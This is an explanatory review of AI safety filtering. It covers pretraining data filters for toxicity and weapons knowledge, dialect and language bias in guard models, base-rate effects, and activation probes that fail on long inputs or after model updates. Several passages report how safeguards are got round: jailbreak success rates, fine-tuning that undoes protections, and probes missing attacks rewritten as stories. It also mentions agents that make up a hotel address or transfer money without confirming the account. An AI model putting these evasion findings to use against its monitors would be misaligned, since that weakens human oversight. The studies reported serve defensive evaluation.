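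The DPO results are more convincing because toxicity fell by much more on both tests for almost the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples gained only about 2 points from the 4chan text. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 10% share of 4chan text, so adding more wasn't always better.

Li and colleagues also tried an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

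Both this study and Longpre and colleagues' used models far smaller than today's chatbots and relied on Perspective to score the output. The results give good reason to doubt that removing all toxic text is best, but they don't show how much of it a developer should keep when training a model hundreds of times larger.

### Removing knowledge about weapons

Filtering has worked better against hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They first flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. They then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove. In some versions they skipped the classifier and removed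 every flagged document.

In a test on labelled documents, the word list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. Its precision on real training data was probably much lower. The list included ordinary terms such as "coronaviruses", and it caught 8.4% of the pretraining documents. When the researchers added the classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94%. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the documents the word list caught were harmless. The researchers accepted many false positives to miss fewer hazardous documents, and their main filters with a classifier used a much lower threshold of about 0.01.

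They tested what knowledge remained in the models with two sets of questions from WMDP, a benchmark on topics related to weapons and cyberattacks. One set was multiple choice. In the other, the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't pick the right one by comparing the options. Guessing gets 25% on both. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column averages four general benchmarks.

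| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The models scored close to chance on hazardous knowledge when they had to rate each answer separately, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of their advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of questions right on the original benchmark, and the researchers had already removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

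General ability barely changed, but these benchmarks would not detect a loss of specialised biology knowledge that a virologist might need. The results may also somewhat overstate how well the filter works. Its terms came from a collection that included the papers used to write the benchmark's questions, so it may work less well on hazards that those papers don't cover.

Filtering's main advantage is that it is hard to reverse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which usually undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers for about 10,000 steps, and the models were still substantially resistant to learning the material. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the computing power required wouldn't stop an attacker, but the cost of collecting good data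 might, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering doesn't help when the prompt contains the missing information. The filtered models did well on questions about a paper when they were given its abstract, so a model with a search tool could recover much of what the filter had removed. An additional method that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text reduced this problem, but none of the defences worked when fine-tuning was combined with information supplied in the prompt.

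### A better test score, but a worse filter

Anthropic tried the same approach on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) had no labelled real documents, so they compared several classifiers on synthetic harmful and harmless ones written by a Claude model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, did best, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on all of the training data would have cost too much, so the team used the smaller model for the full scan and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

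They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss, and the results on maths were noisy.

Adding Sonnet made the filter worse. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones they used to compare the classifiers. Abuse detectors failed in the same way in cross-dataset tests, and the team noticed the problem with their filter only because they trained models on the filtered data. The gap between F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 was also too small to be strong evidence that Sonnet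 would be the better filter.

Anthropic's filter seems much less effective than O'Brien and colleagues', but much of the difference may come from the tests used. On multiple-choice questions, the filters in the previous table removed 42% to 50% of the advantage over guessing, not far from Anthropic's 33%.

Both teams removed whole documents, so one hazardous paragraph could remove an entire textbook chapter from the training data. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, describes filtering individual tokens instead. The researchers used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. Filtering tokens gave a better trade-off than filtering documents, and for a model with 1.8 billion parameters it slowed learning of the subject as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Models trained this way kept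 their abilities in related fields.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers have also started to remove hazardous material from the training data of much larger models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills.

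Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't a clean test of pretraining filters, though. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. The base model could already have learned about hacking from Kimi K3's pretraining data. More generally, finding and exploiting a software flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing one. Even if a developer removes documents about attacks, a model that is very good at programming may work out much of what they contained.

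### Is a topic easier to filter than a tone?

The evidence so far suggests that factual knowledge is easier to filter out than toxicity. Removing about 8% of documents brought one measure of hazardous biology knowledge down to chance. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter removed 39% of the data, but the model's toxicity score on the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts fell only from 85 to 55.

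O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts appear in only a small share of documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily guess them. A model can pick up a tendency to be rude from novels, arguments or song lyrics, and rudeness requires no special knowledge. The same may be true of a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien's team tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), whose developers used a classifier to find unsafe web text and rewrote some of it in a safer context. The filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

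Technical subjects also have a distinctive vocabulary, so a simple word list could reach 98% recall. But hateful text often contains no slurs, and pages that condemn a slur may quote it.

In other ways, a topic is harder to filter than toxicity. People can often recognise an insult by reading it, but the same virology paper could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. The filter has no information about how the paper will be used, so the developer has to decide in advance how much legitimate knowledge to give up. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this decision by using an existing benchmark to define what to remove. A single document left in the data could also matter a great deal if it contains the missing step of a dangerous procedure and the model memorises it, whereas a few rude pages will make little difference to how rude the model's output is.

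The best candidates for filtering are specialised facts that few legitimate users need and that are hard to find elsewhere. Filtering is less promising for manners, which later training can change, and for general skills such as programming, which developers want to keep.

### What do developers disclose?

Outsiders can study C4's word list because both the list and the original web pages are public. Most developers reveal much less. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known language models released up to early 2023. All had some kind of quality filter, but only four had a known toxicity filter: T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM. LaMDA used a classifier, and the other three used simple rules such as word lists.

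By 2025 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. Google did so in its report on the open-weight Gemma 3 models, for example. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the results. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a model knows little about a subject because a filter removed it or because it was rare in the data to begin with. They also can't check whether the filter removed the same kinds of harmless pages that C4's word list did.

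## Which users and languages bear the errors?

A filter's average error rate can be low even when the rate is very high for one group of users. Researchers first showed this for speakers of African-American English, a dialect that many African Americans use in writing as well as in speech. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one classifier on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets. They sorted the test tweets by dialect, using a model that infers it from a tweet's words. The table gives the percentage of tweets that the classifier called offensive or abusive but the annotators did not.

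| Training data | Label | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0 | 4.5 |

Accuracy can hide a classifier's errors on harmless tweets in African-American English. The Davidson classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of the tweets in African-American English and only 87.5% of those in White-aligned English. Annotators had labeled 77% of the whole set offensive, and a higher share of the tweets in African-American English, so the harmless ones that the classifier got wrong barely affected its accuracy.

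The opposite error was more common for White-aligned tweets. The Founta classifier passed as harmless 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled spam, abusive or hateful, compared with 4.2% of those in African-American English.

### Annotators, topics or vocabulary?

Sap and colleagues suspected that annotators misread African-American English, and tested this on 1,351 tweets. One group of crowd workers saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. When rating tweets in African-American English, the first group answered that the tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the second group and 30.1% for the third. Annotators' ignorance of the dialect therefore seems to explain part of the gap. However, three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have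 changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

The way researchers collected the data probably contributed too, as with the tweets about football commentators. Davidson and colleagues started from a list of hate speech terms. African Americans use some of these terms among themselves without hostility, so the dataset probably contains few ordinary tweets in the dialect.

Vocabulary also complicates the measurement. The dialect model relies on words, and some words it associates with African-American English are swear words in other dialects, so the same word can put a tweet in the African-American group and raise its toxicity score. To avoid this, Sap and colleagues used 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their own race. The Davidson classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African-American users and 13.5% for White users, a ratio of 1.5, compared with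 2.1 when dialect was inferred. The smaller ratio may be more accurate, or it may be smaller because many African Americans don't tweet in the dialect. Either ratio is an accurate measure of bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in each group, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six tools on tweets, YouTube text and two sets of spoken interviews, controlling for grammar, types of words and meaning. Most of the tools were still biased against African-American English, so differences in topic can't fully explain the bias.

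Developers can reduce the problem without new labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to discourage a hate speech classifier from relying on signs of African-American English. This substantially lowered the false positive rate on text in the dialect and hardly affected hate speech detection. OpenAI later used adversarial training with customer messages.

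### What detoxification did to the same speakers

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when a language model learns from such labels. Using a set of online comments that Jigsaw released, they detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments; PPLM, the steering method that Welbl and colleagues also tested; GeDi, in which a smaller model adjusts GPT-2's word probabilities; and an output filter that picks the least toxic of ten continuations.

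"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured the damage from detoxification with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so higher means worse prediction. PPLM, one detoxification method, multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The paper tested dialect on pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African-American and White-aligned English, which rules out topic as an explanation. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions as on the White-aligned ones. Under the strongest plotted setting of GeDi, another detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high.

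That last number is hard to interpret, because a method can give some words almost no probability and still produce readable text. The human ratings are more useful. Crowd workers compared the detoxified models' continuations with the original GPT-2's on 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but they strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English. Workers chose GeDi's continuation as the more on-topic one half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones.

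Xu and colleagues blame both mislabeled comments and the large amount of abuse aimed at minorities in the training data. Every method they tested used the same comments, so their experiment can't separate the two causes. It also can't rule out distribution shift, since tweets in African-American English may resemble Jigsaw's comments less than White-aligned tweets do. Welbl and colleagues' training filters had a similar but smaller effect on a different model.

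Newer models still handle African-American English differently from standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them tended to prefer standard English continuations even after text in African-American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score replies during training, are 4% less accurate on average on text close to the dialect. A reward model is built much like a guard model, but it is used to pick the better reply, so the 4% figure doesn't measure false alarms.

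### Fairness audits of newer classifiers

The nearest thing to a fairness audit of guard models is Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*. They tested four commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Jigsaw (Perspective), Google Cloud and Clarifai, on English comments that Jigsaw had labelled by the group they mention. Their main measure was the demographic parity gap,

|P(flagged | minority group) − P(flagged | majority group)|.

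For OpenAI's service, the gap was 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. The first figure means that the service flagged comments mentioning heterosexual people and comments mentioning other orientations at rates 13 percentage points apart. In comments that mentioned both ethnicity and gender, the ethnicity gap rose to 0.104, though the gender gap fell.

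These gaps are weak evidence of unfair treatment. They compare overall flag rates, so they could reflect real differences in toxicity. The formula also takes the absolute value, so the gaps don't show which group was flagged more often. A program that flags comments at random, or flags all of them, has no gap. Google's service had the smallest gaps, but it also flagged far more comments than the others. The labels describe the people mentioned in a comment, who may not be the people who wrote it, so an audit of how a filter treats gay users would need messages from gay users.

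*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) had already found that "racial bias" means different things in different studies of African-American English. Jigsaw's comments have human toxicity labels, so false positive rates by group could have been calculated here and would have been more informative.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026), a larger comparison, tested four guard models on the same items from six benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful. WildGuard flagged 13.1% of the harmless items and missed 10.9% of the harmful ones, while ShieldGemma 9B flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%. The comparison has no breakdown by group or dialect, so it doesn't show whose messages the guards got wrong.

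Hu gives separate results for general-purpose models on 100 harmless ToxiGen statements about social groups. Mistral 7B flagged 61% of them, compared with 40% of harmless items overall. But Qwen2.5 7B flagged 12%, compared with 15% overall, and OLMo 2 7B flagged 1%, compared with 10%. So mentioning a group doesn't reliably raise the false alarm rate in these models. OLMo rarely flagged the harmless statements, but it also missed 72% of the hateful statements about the same groups.

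Other studies report that the chatbot itself treats groups unevenly, which is a separate failure. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B responded to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by declining to say anything discriminatory. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also examines how refusals vary with the group mentioned in the request. Users may be unable to tell whether the guard or the chatbot refused, but retraining the guard won't fix the chatbot's refusals.

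None of these studies measures how often guard models flag harmless messages in African-American English, so it would be wrong to assume that they share the old fivefold gap. Their broader pretraining might help, but the people and models that labelled their training data may have misjudged the dialect. Xu and colleagues' paired tweets would make an easy first test, because a guard model that detects harm should give both versions of a harmless tweet the same label.

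### Translated benchmarks

There is much more evidence on languages. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guard models on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, combining real chatbot conversations with translations of WildGuard's training data. They compared these models with other guards on English benchmarks and on translations of those benchmarks. The table gives F1 for unsafe items, averaged over the languages in each translated set.

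| Classifier | OpenAI moderation, English | OpenAI moderation, translated | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 79.9 | 61.5 | 91.2 | 38.5 |
| DuoGuard | 70.9 | 49.4 | 89.2 | 41.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.4 | 68.1 | 82.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.7 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 7B) | 74.4 | 69.5 | 93.9 | 86.4 |

The comparison on OpenAI's set mostly isolates the effect of language, because Google Translate produced the other versions from the same English items. All five classifiers do worse on the translations, losing between 5 and 21 points. English scores don't predict the size of the loss, since MD-Judge has the best English score on this set and loses 18 points. PolyGuard's multilingual training gave it the highest translated score on MultiJail, but its drop from English is no smaller than Llama Guard 3's on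 either benchmark.

Comparing a guard's results across languages is also of little use when its policy doesn't cover the subject being tested. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma 27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. ShieldGemma's standard policy has no rule against misinformation, so these rates are a poor measure of how well it handles Nepali or Igbo.

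Translated benchmarks keep the English labels. This seems to work, since reviewers of PolyGuard's data nearly always gave a translation the same label as its original. But a translated prompt still describes the crimes and insults that an English speaker thought of.

### Locally written tests

For *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, half harmful and half harmless but similar in wording. They compared their own guard, Breeze Guard, with Granite Guardian 3.3 on these prompts. The table gives F1 scores, with Breeze Guard in its faster mode, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

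| Test | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard |
|---|---|---|
| All Taiwanese prompts | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Financial fraud | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Hatred of social groups | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ToxicChat (English) | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The scores only partly support Hsu and colleagues' conclusion that general guards lack knowledge of Taiwanese culture. Granite Guardian made no mistakes on the political prompts, even though they are full of local slang, such as a nickname that compares one party's supporters to the Taliban. Insults look hostile even to an outsider, whereas a fake delivery notice is polite. Granite Guardian's policy may also concern what users ask a chatbot to do, and a scam message pasted into the prompt contains no request. Testing the same scam messages in English would show how much of the gap comes from the language and culture.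 The benchmark also favors Breeze Guard, because its developers wrote the benchmark around the six categories they trained it on.

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), a study of Bengali, shows why a guard and the model it protects need separate tests. Its 879 prompts cover harms in Bangladesh, such as dowry violence and the sale of yaba, a methamphetamine pill. Native speakers wrote 309 of the prompts and reviewed the other 570, which a Claude model generated. Each request came in up to five versions. The first column of figures gives the percentage of replies from 18 chatbots that were at least partly harmful, and the others give the percentage of prompts that each of two guards flagged.

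| Version of the request | Harmful replies | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 50.4 | 92.5 | 99.4 |
| English, from a "researcher" | 53.4 | 51.5 | 90.2 |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 63.3 | 96.6 | 90.1 |
| Bengali, casual | 45.8 | 88.9 | 82.5 |
| Bengali, from an official | 55.7 | 75.7 | 83.9 |

The study's main result, a 17-point gap between newspaper-style and casual Bengali, is a failure of the chatbots, which tended to treat the newspaper version as a writing task and put the harmful details in an article. Llama Guard 4 caught this version more often than any other, and its worst result was in English, when the user claimed to be a researcher. gpt-oss-safeguard, however, scored 9 to 17 points lower in Bengali than on direct English requests. The versions differ in the user's excuse as well as in style, so language alone doesn't explain these gaps.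 All the prompts are meant to be harmful, so the study can't show how often the guards block harmless Bengali messages.

Switching languages doesn't always weaken a chatbot's safeguards either. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) varied the language and the setting of national security requests separately, for example by replacing an American test site with a Korean one. Chatbots generally gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, but when the researchers removed the jailbreak wording, open models gave more harmful answers in Korean. The researchers did not test guards.

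### How a new mix of users changes the average

Even a filter that treats each group exactly as before can get a different average error rate when its users change. The overall false positive rate is

F = Σ w<sub>g</sub> f<sub>g</sub>,

where f<sub>g</sub> is the false positive rate for group g and w<sub>g</sub> is that group's share of harmless messages.

The Davidson classifier's false-positive rates are 46.3% for African-American English and 9.0% for White-aligned English. If a website's users write only in these two dialects, and 5% of the harmless posts are in African-American English, the overall rate is 0.05 × 46.3 + 0.95 × 9.0, or 10.9%. If more speakers of African-American English join and that share rises to 30%, the overall rate nearly doubles to 20.2%, even though the classifier and its rate for each dialect haven't changed.

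The average can also rise while the filter improves for everyone. Suppose the website retrains the classifier during this growth and lowers the two rates to 36% and 8%. The overall rate still rises from 10.9% to 16.4%. An operator who saw only the average might undo the retraining.

A benchmark's average false positive rate also weights each group by its share of the harmless items. If 1% of those items are in African-American English, a 46.3% false positive rate on them raises the average from 9.0% to less than 9.4%. Measuring each group separately avoids this, but an operator needs roughly 450 harmless messages from a group to measure a false positive rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points. Most chatbot users never state their dialect or ethnicity, so it is often easiest to start by breaking the rates down by language. Other changes in traffic can also alter the rates within each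 group.

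## What goes wrong when traffic or models change after deployment?

A filter stays the same after release until someone retrains it or moves its threshold, but the traffic it screens and the language model it protects keep changing. New users can raise the average error rate even if the rate for each group stays the same, and they can change the share of traffic that is unsafe. New uses bring new kinds of harm, and familiar harms also appear in new formats, such as very long documents or records of an agent's actions. Developers also replace the underlying language model, which matters most for probes because they read its activations. A guard model reads only text, so an update affects it mainly if the new model writes differently.

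Companionship has become a common use of AI. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% said they had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI. Someone who confides in a chatbot or asks it for advice may never request anything dangerous. The harm could come from a reply that encourages them to drop their friends or stop taking a medicine, and a policy written around weapons and crime may not cover that. Coding agents, by contrast, can do harm without writing anything objectionable, by deleting a file or running a command.

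### The same filter at three base rates

The simplest change is in how much of the traffic is unsafe. If π is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a filter's recall stays at 90% and its false positive rate stays at 1%. The table shows the filter's results on a million messages.

| Share of traffic that is unsafe | Unsafe messages caught | Unsafe messages missed | False alarms | Precision |
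|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 63,000 | 7,000 | 9,300 | 87% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The base rate in the first row is close to ToxicChat's. The one in the last row is also plausible, since Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in only 0.017% of a sample of prompts from OpenAI's customers. A company could move from the first row towards the last by adding its chatbot to office software, where most people want help with tasks like spreadsheets.

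Precision collapses because there are fewer unsafe messages to catch, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. A harmless message has the same 1% chance of being flagged in every row, but a flag is weaker evidence that a message is unsafe when the base rate is lower. Suspending an account after a few flags might be reasonable at 87% precision, but at 0.9% almost everyone suspended would be innocent. To get back to 50% precision at the lowest base rate with the same recall, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000.

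An operator who responds by raising the threshold will also miss more of the remaining unsafe messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm involved. Missing ten insults in a million messages hardly matters, but missing ten people planning an attack could matter.

### Long documents and the Gemini probes

A change in input format can also change recall and the false positive rate, sometimes drastically. The clearest measurements come from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who studied probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short inputs, then tested them on long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens in the harmless set. They made each long input by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. The attack request could come at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

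They tried several ways to combine the scores of individual tokens into one score for the whole input. The simplest probe takes a plain average. An attention probe takes a weighted average,

Σ w<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub> / Σ w<sub>j</sub>,

where v<sub>j</sub> is the score of token j and w<sub>j</sub> is a weight that the probe has learned to make larger for relevant tokens. MultiMax probes use only the highest-scoring tokens. The probe that the team selected for further experiments computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. All figures in the table are percentages.

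| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax (three versions) | 8.4–15.3 | 0.0–0.4 | 7.8–82.1 |
| Best ten-token window (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

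The attention probe performs almost as well as the selected probe on short attacks, but misses 29 times as many long attacks as the selected probe does. An operator who tested only short inputs would have had little reason to prefer either.

In a plain average, a 100-token request in a 900,000-token input contributes only one nine-thousandth of the score. The attention probe gives each harmless token less weight, but there are nearly 900,000 of them, so their combined weight is still large.

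Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of a false alarm would then be 0.1% for an input of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Averaging over ten tokens first makes a single odd token less likely to trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues also chose the thresholds on validation data without any long inputs, so they could not have detected these errors at that step.

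Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe too, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for long inputs don't fit in the chips' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program, found another design that did well without that training, missing 4.8% of the long attacks and flagging 1.7% of the harmless long inputs.

Even with a better design, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, a format it hadn't been trained on. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data to generalise broadly. Their results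 support this for long inputs, where they trained the same kind of probe with and without long inputs in the training data. They didn't run that comparison for stories, so it's unclear how much training on more varied data would help there.

### A new model under an old probe

A probe's weights fit one version of a language model. If an update changes how the model represents harmful requests, the weights may no longer work.

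In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a text. They then simulated a model update by adding random noise to the embeddings. A small amount of noise lowered the classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one.

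The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its mistakes had confidence above 80%. Predictions with 90% confidence were correct 56% of the time. Confidence can stay high on mistakes because noise can move a score from one side of the threshold to far on the other, and the classifier assigns high confidence to any score far from the threshold.

The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, which added noise to embeddings, is good evidence that a broken classifier can look confident. It is poor evidence that ordinary updates break classifiers, because the noise was much larger than they describe. They say it turns each embedding by about 1°, but their formula adds an independent error of about 0.02 to each of 896 numbers. Together, those errors have a length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, while the embedding itself has a length of 1, so they turn it by about 31°.

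The paper reports a similar collapse from adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This result is odd because the change would move every score by nearly the same amount, so the order of the comments, and therefore the AUC, should hardly change. There may be a mistake in how the test was run. The paper lists the size of the drift in real updates as an open question.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used real updates instead. He trained probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests that resemble safe ones. He then updated the models and ran the original probes on them. Some updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others were LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the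 same on a quantised model. The table gives the percentage of tests in which a probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70.

| Update | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9 | 0 |
| LoRA | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| QLoRA | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Fine-tuning often damages a probe, but it rarely causes a collapse like the one in the simulation. The median loss was 0.04 for LoRA and 0.06 for QLoRA. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that quantisation alone did little harm, but that training a model to refuse harmful requests lowered the performance of its old probes by 8.1 points in one case.

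The damage depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Performance dropped sharply in 57% of tests for probes that detected personal information, 36% for those that detected harmful prompts, and only 8% for those that distinguished unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, because the models still represented the difference between the two kinds of text, but in another direction.

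Duan's percentages may be too pessimistic for a real product because they cover probes at six depths in each model, and a developer would normally keep only the best one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, chose one layer for each probe and tested the probes on 16 updates of public models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it afterwards.

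The AUC changed by at most 0.006 in each of the 18 main tests, so the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. But the false positive rate at the old threshold at least doubled in ten of the tests, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In one test it fell by at least half, which made the filter more permissive than intended.

An update can raise the false positive rate without changing the AUC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The prompts are still in the same order, so the AUC is the same. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire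 and Kim predicted the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests using only the new mean and standard deviation.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine tests and only two from the other nine. The two sets differ in the kind of update and in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so it's hard to say which updates are most dangerous. Shire and Kim also assume that a developer keeps the old probe and threshold after an update. A company that retrains its probes or resets their thresholds for every release would avoid much of the problem.

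### Guard models on agent records

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by searching the web, editing files or sending email. The record of a run lists the user's request, each action and its result. Guard models were trained mostly on prompts and replies, and they often do badly on these records.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 536 synthetic records of agent runs, 400 of them unsafe. The danger comes from the agent's own mistakes, such as transferring money without confirming the account number or making up a hotel's address after the lookup fails. In these runs, the user's request is harmless and nobody attacks the agent.

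| Guard | Unsafe runs caught (%) | Safe runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.5 | 9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.25 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.25 | 0 |
| AgentDoG (Llama version) | 91.5 | 86 |
| AgentDoG (Qwen version) | 95.8 | 93 |

ShieldGemma caught one unsafe run out of 400. AgentDoG, which its developers built for agent records, flagged nearly every run. The Qwen version was right 73% of the time, slightly less often than a program that flagged every run.

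The low recall of the first three is partly due to their policies, which cover hate, weapons and crime but not inventing a hotel's address. Wang and colleagues used each guard's standard prompt, but gave general-purpose models a list of the five kinds of mistake to look for. With that list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 87.5% of the unsafe runs and flagged 24% of the safe ones. When the researchers cut the unsafe records off right after the first risky action, it caught only 40%. This second test is closer to the task of a live filter, which has to step in before the damage is complete.

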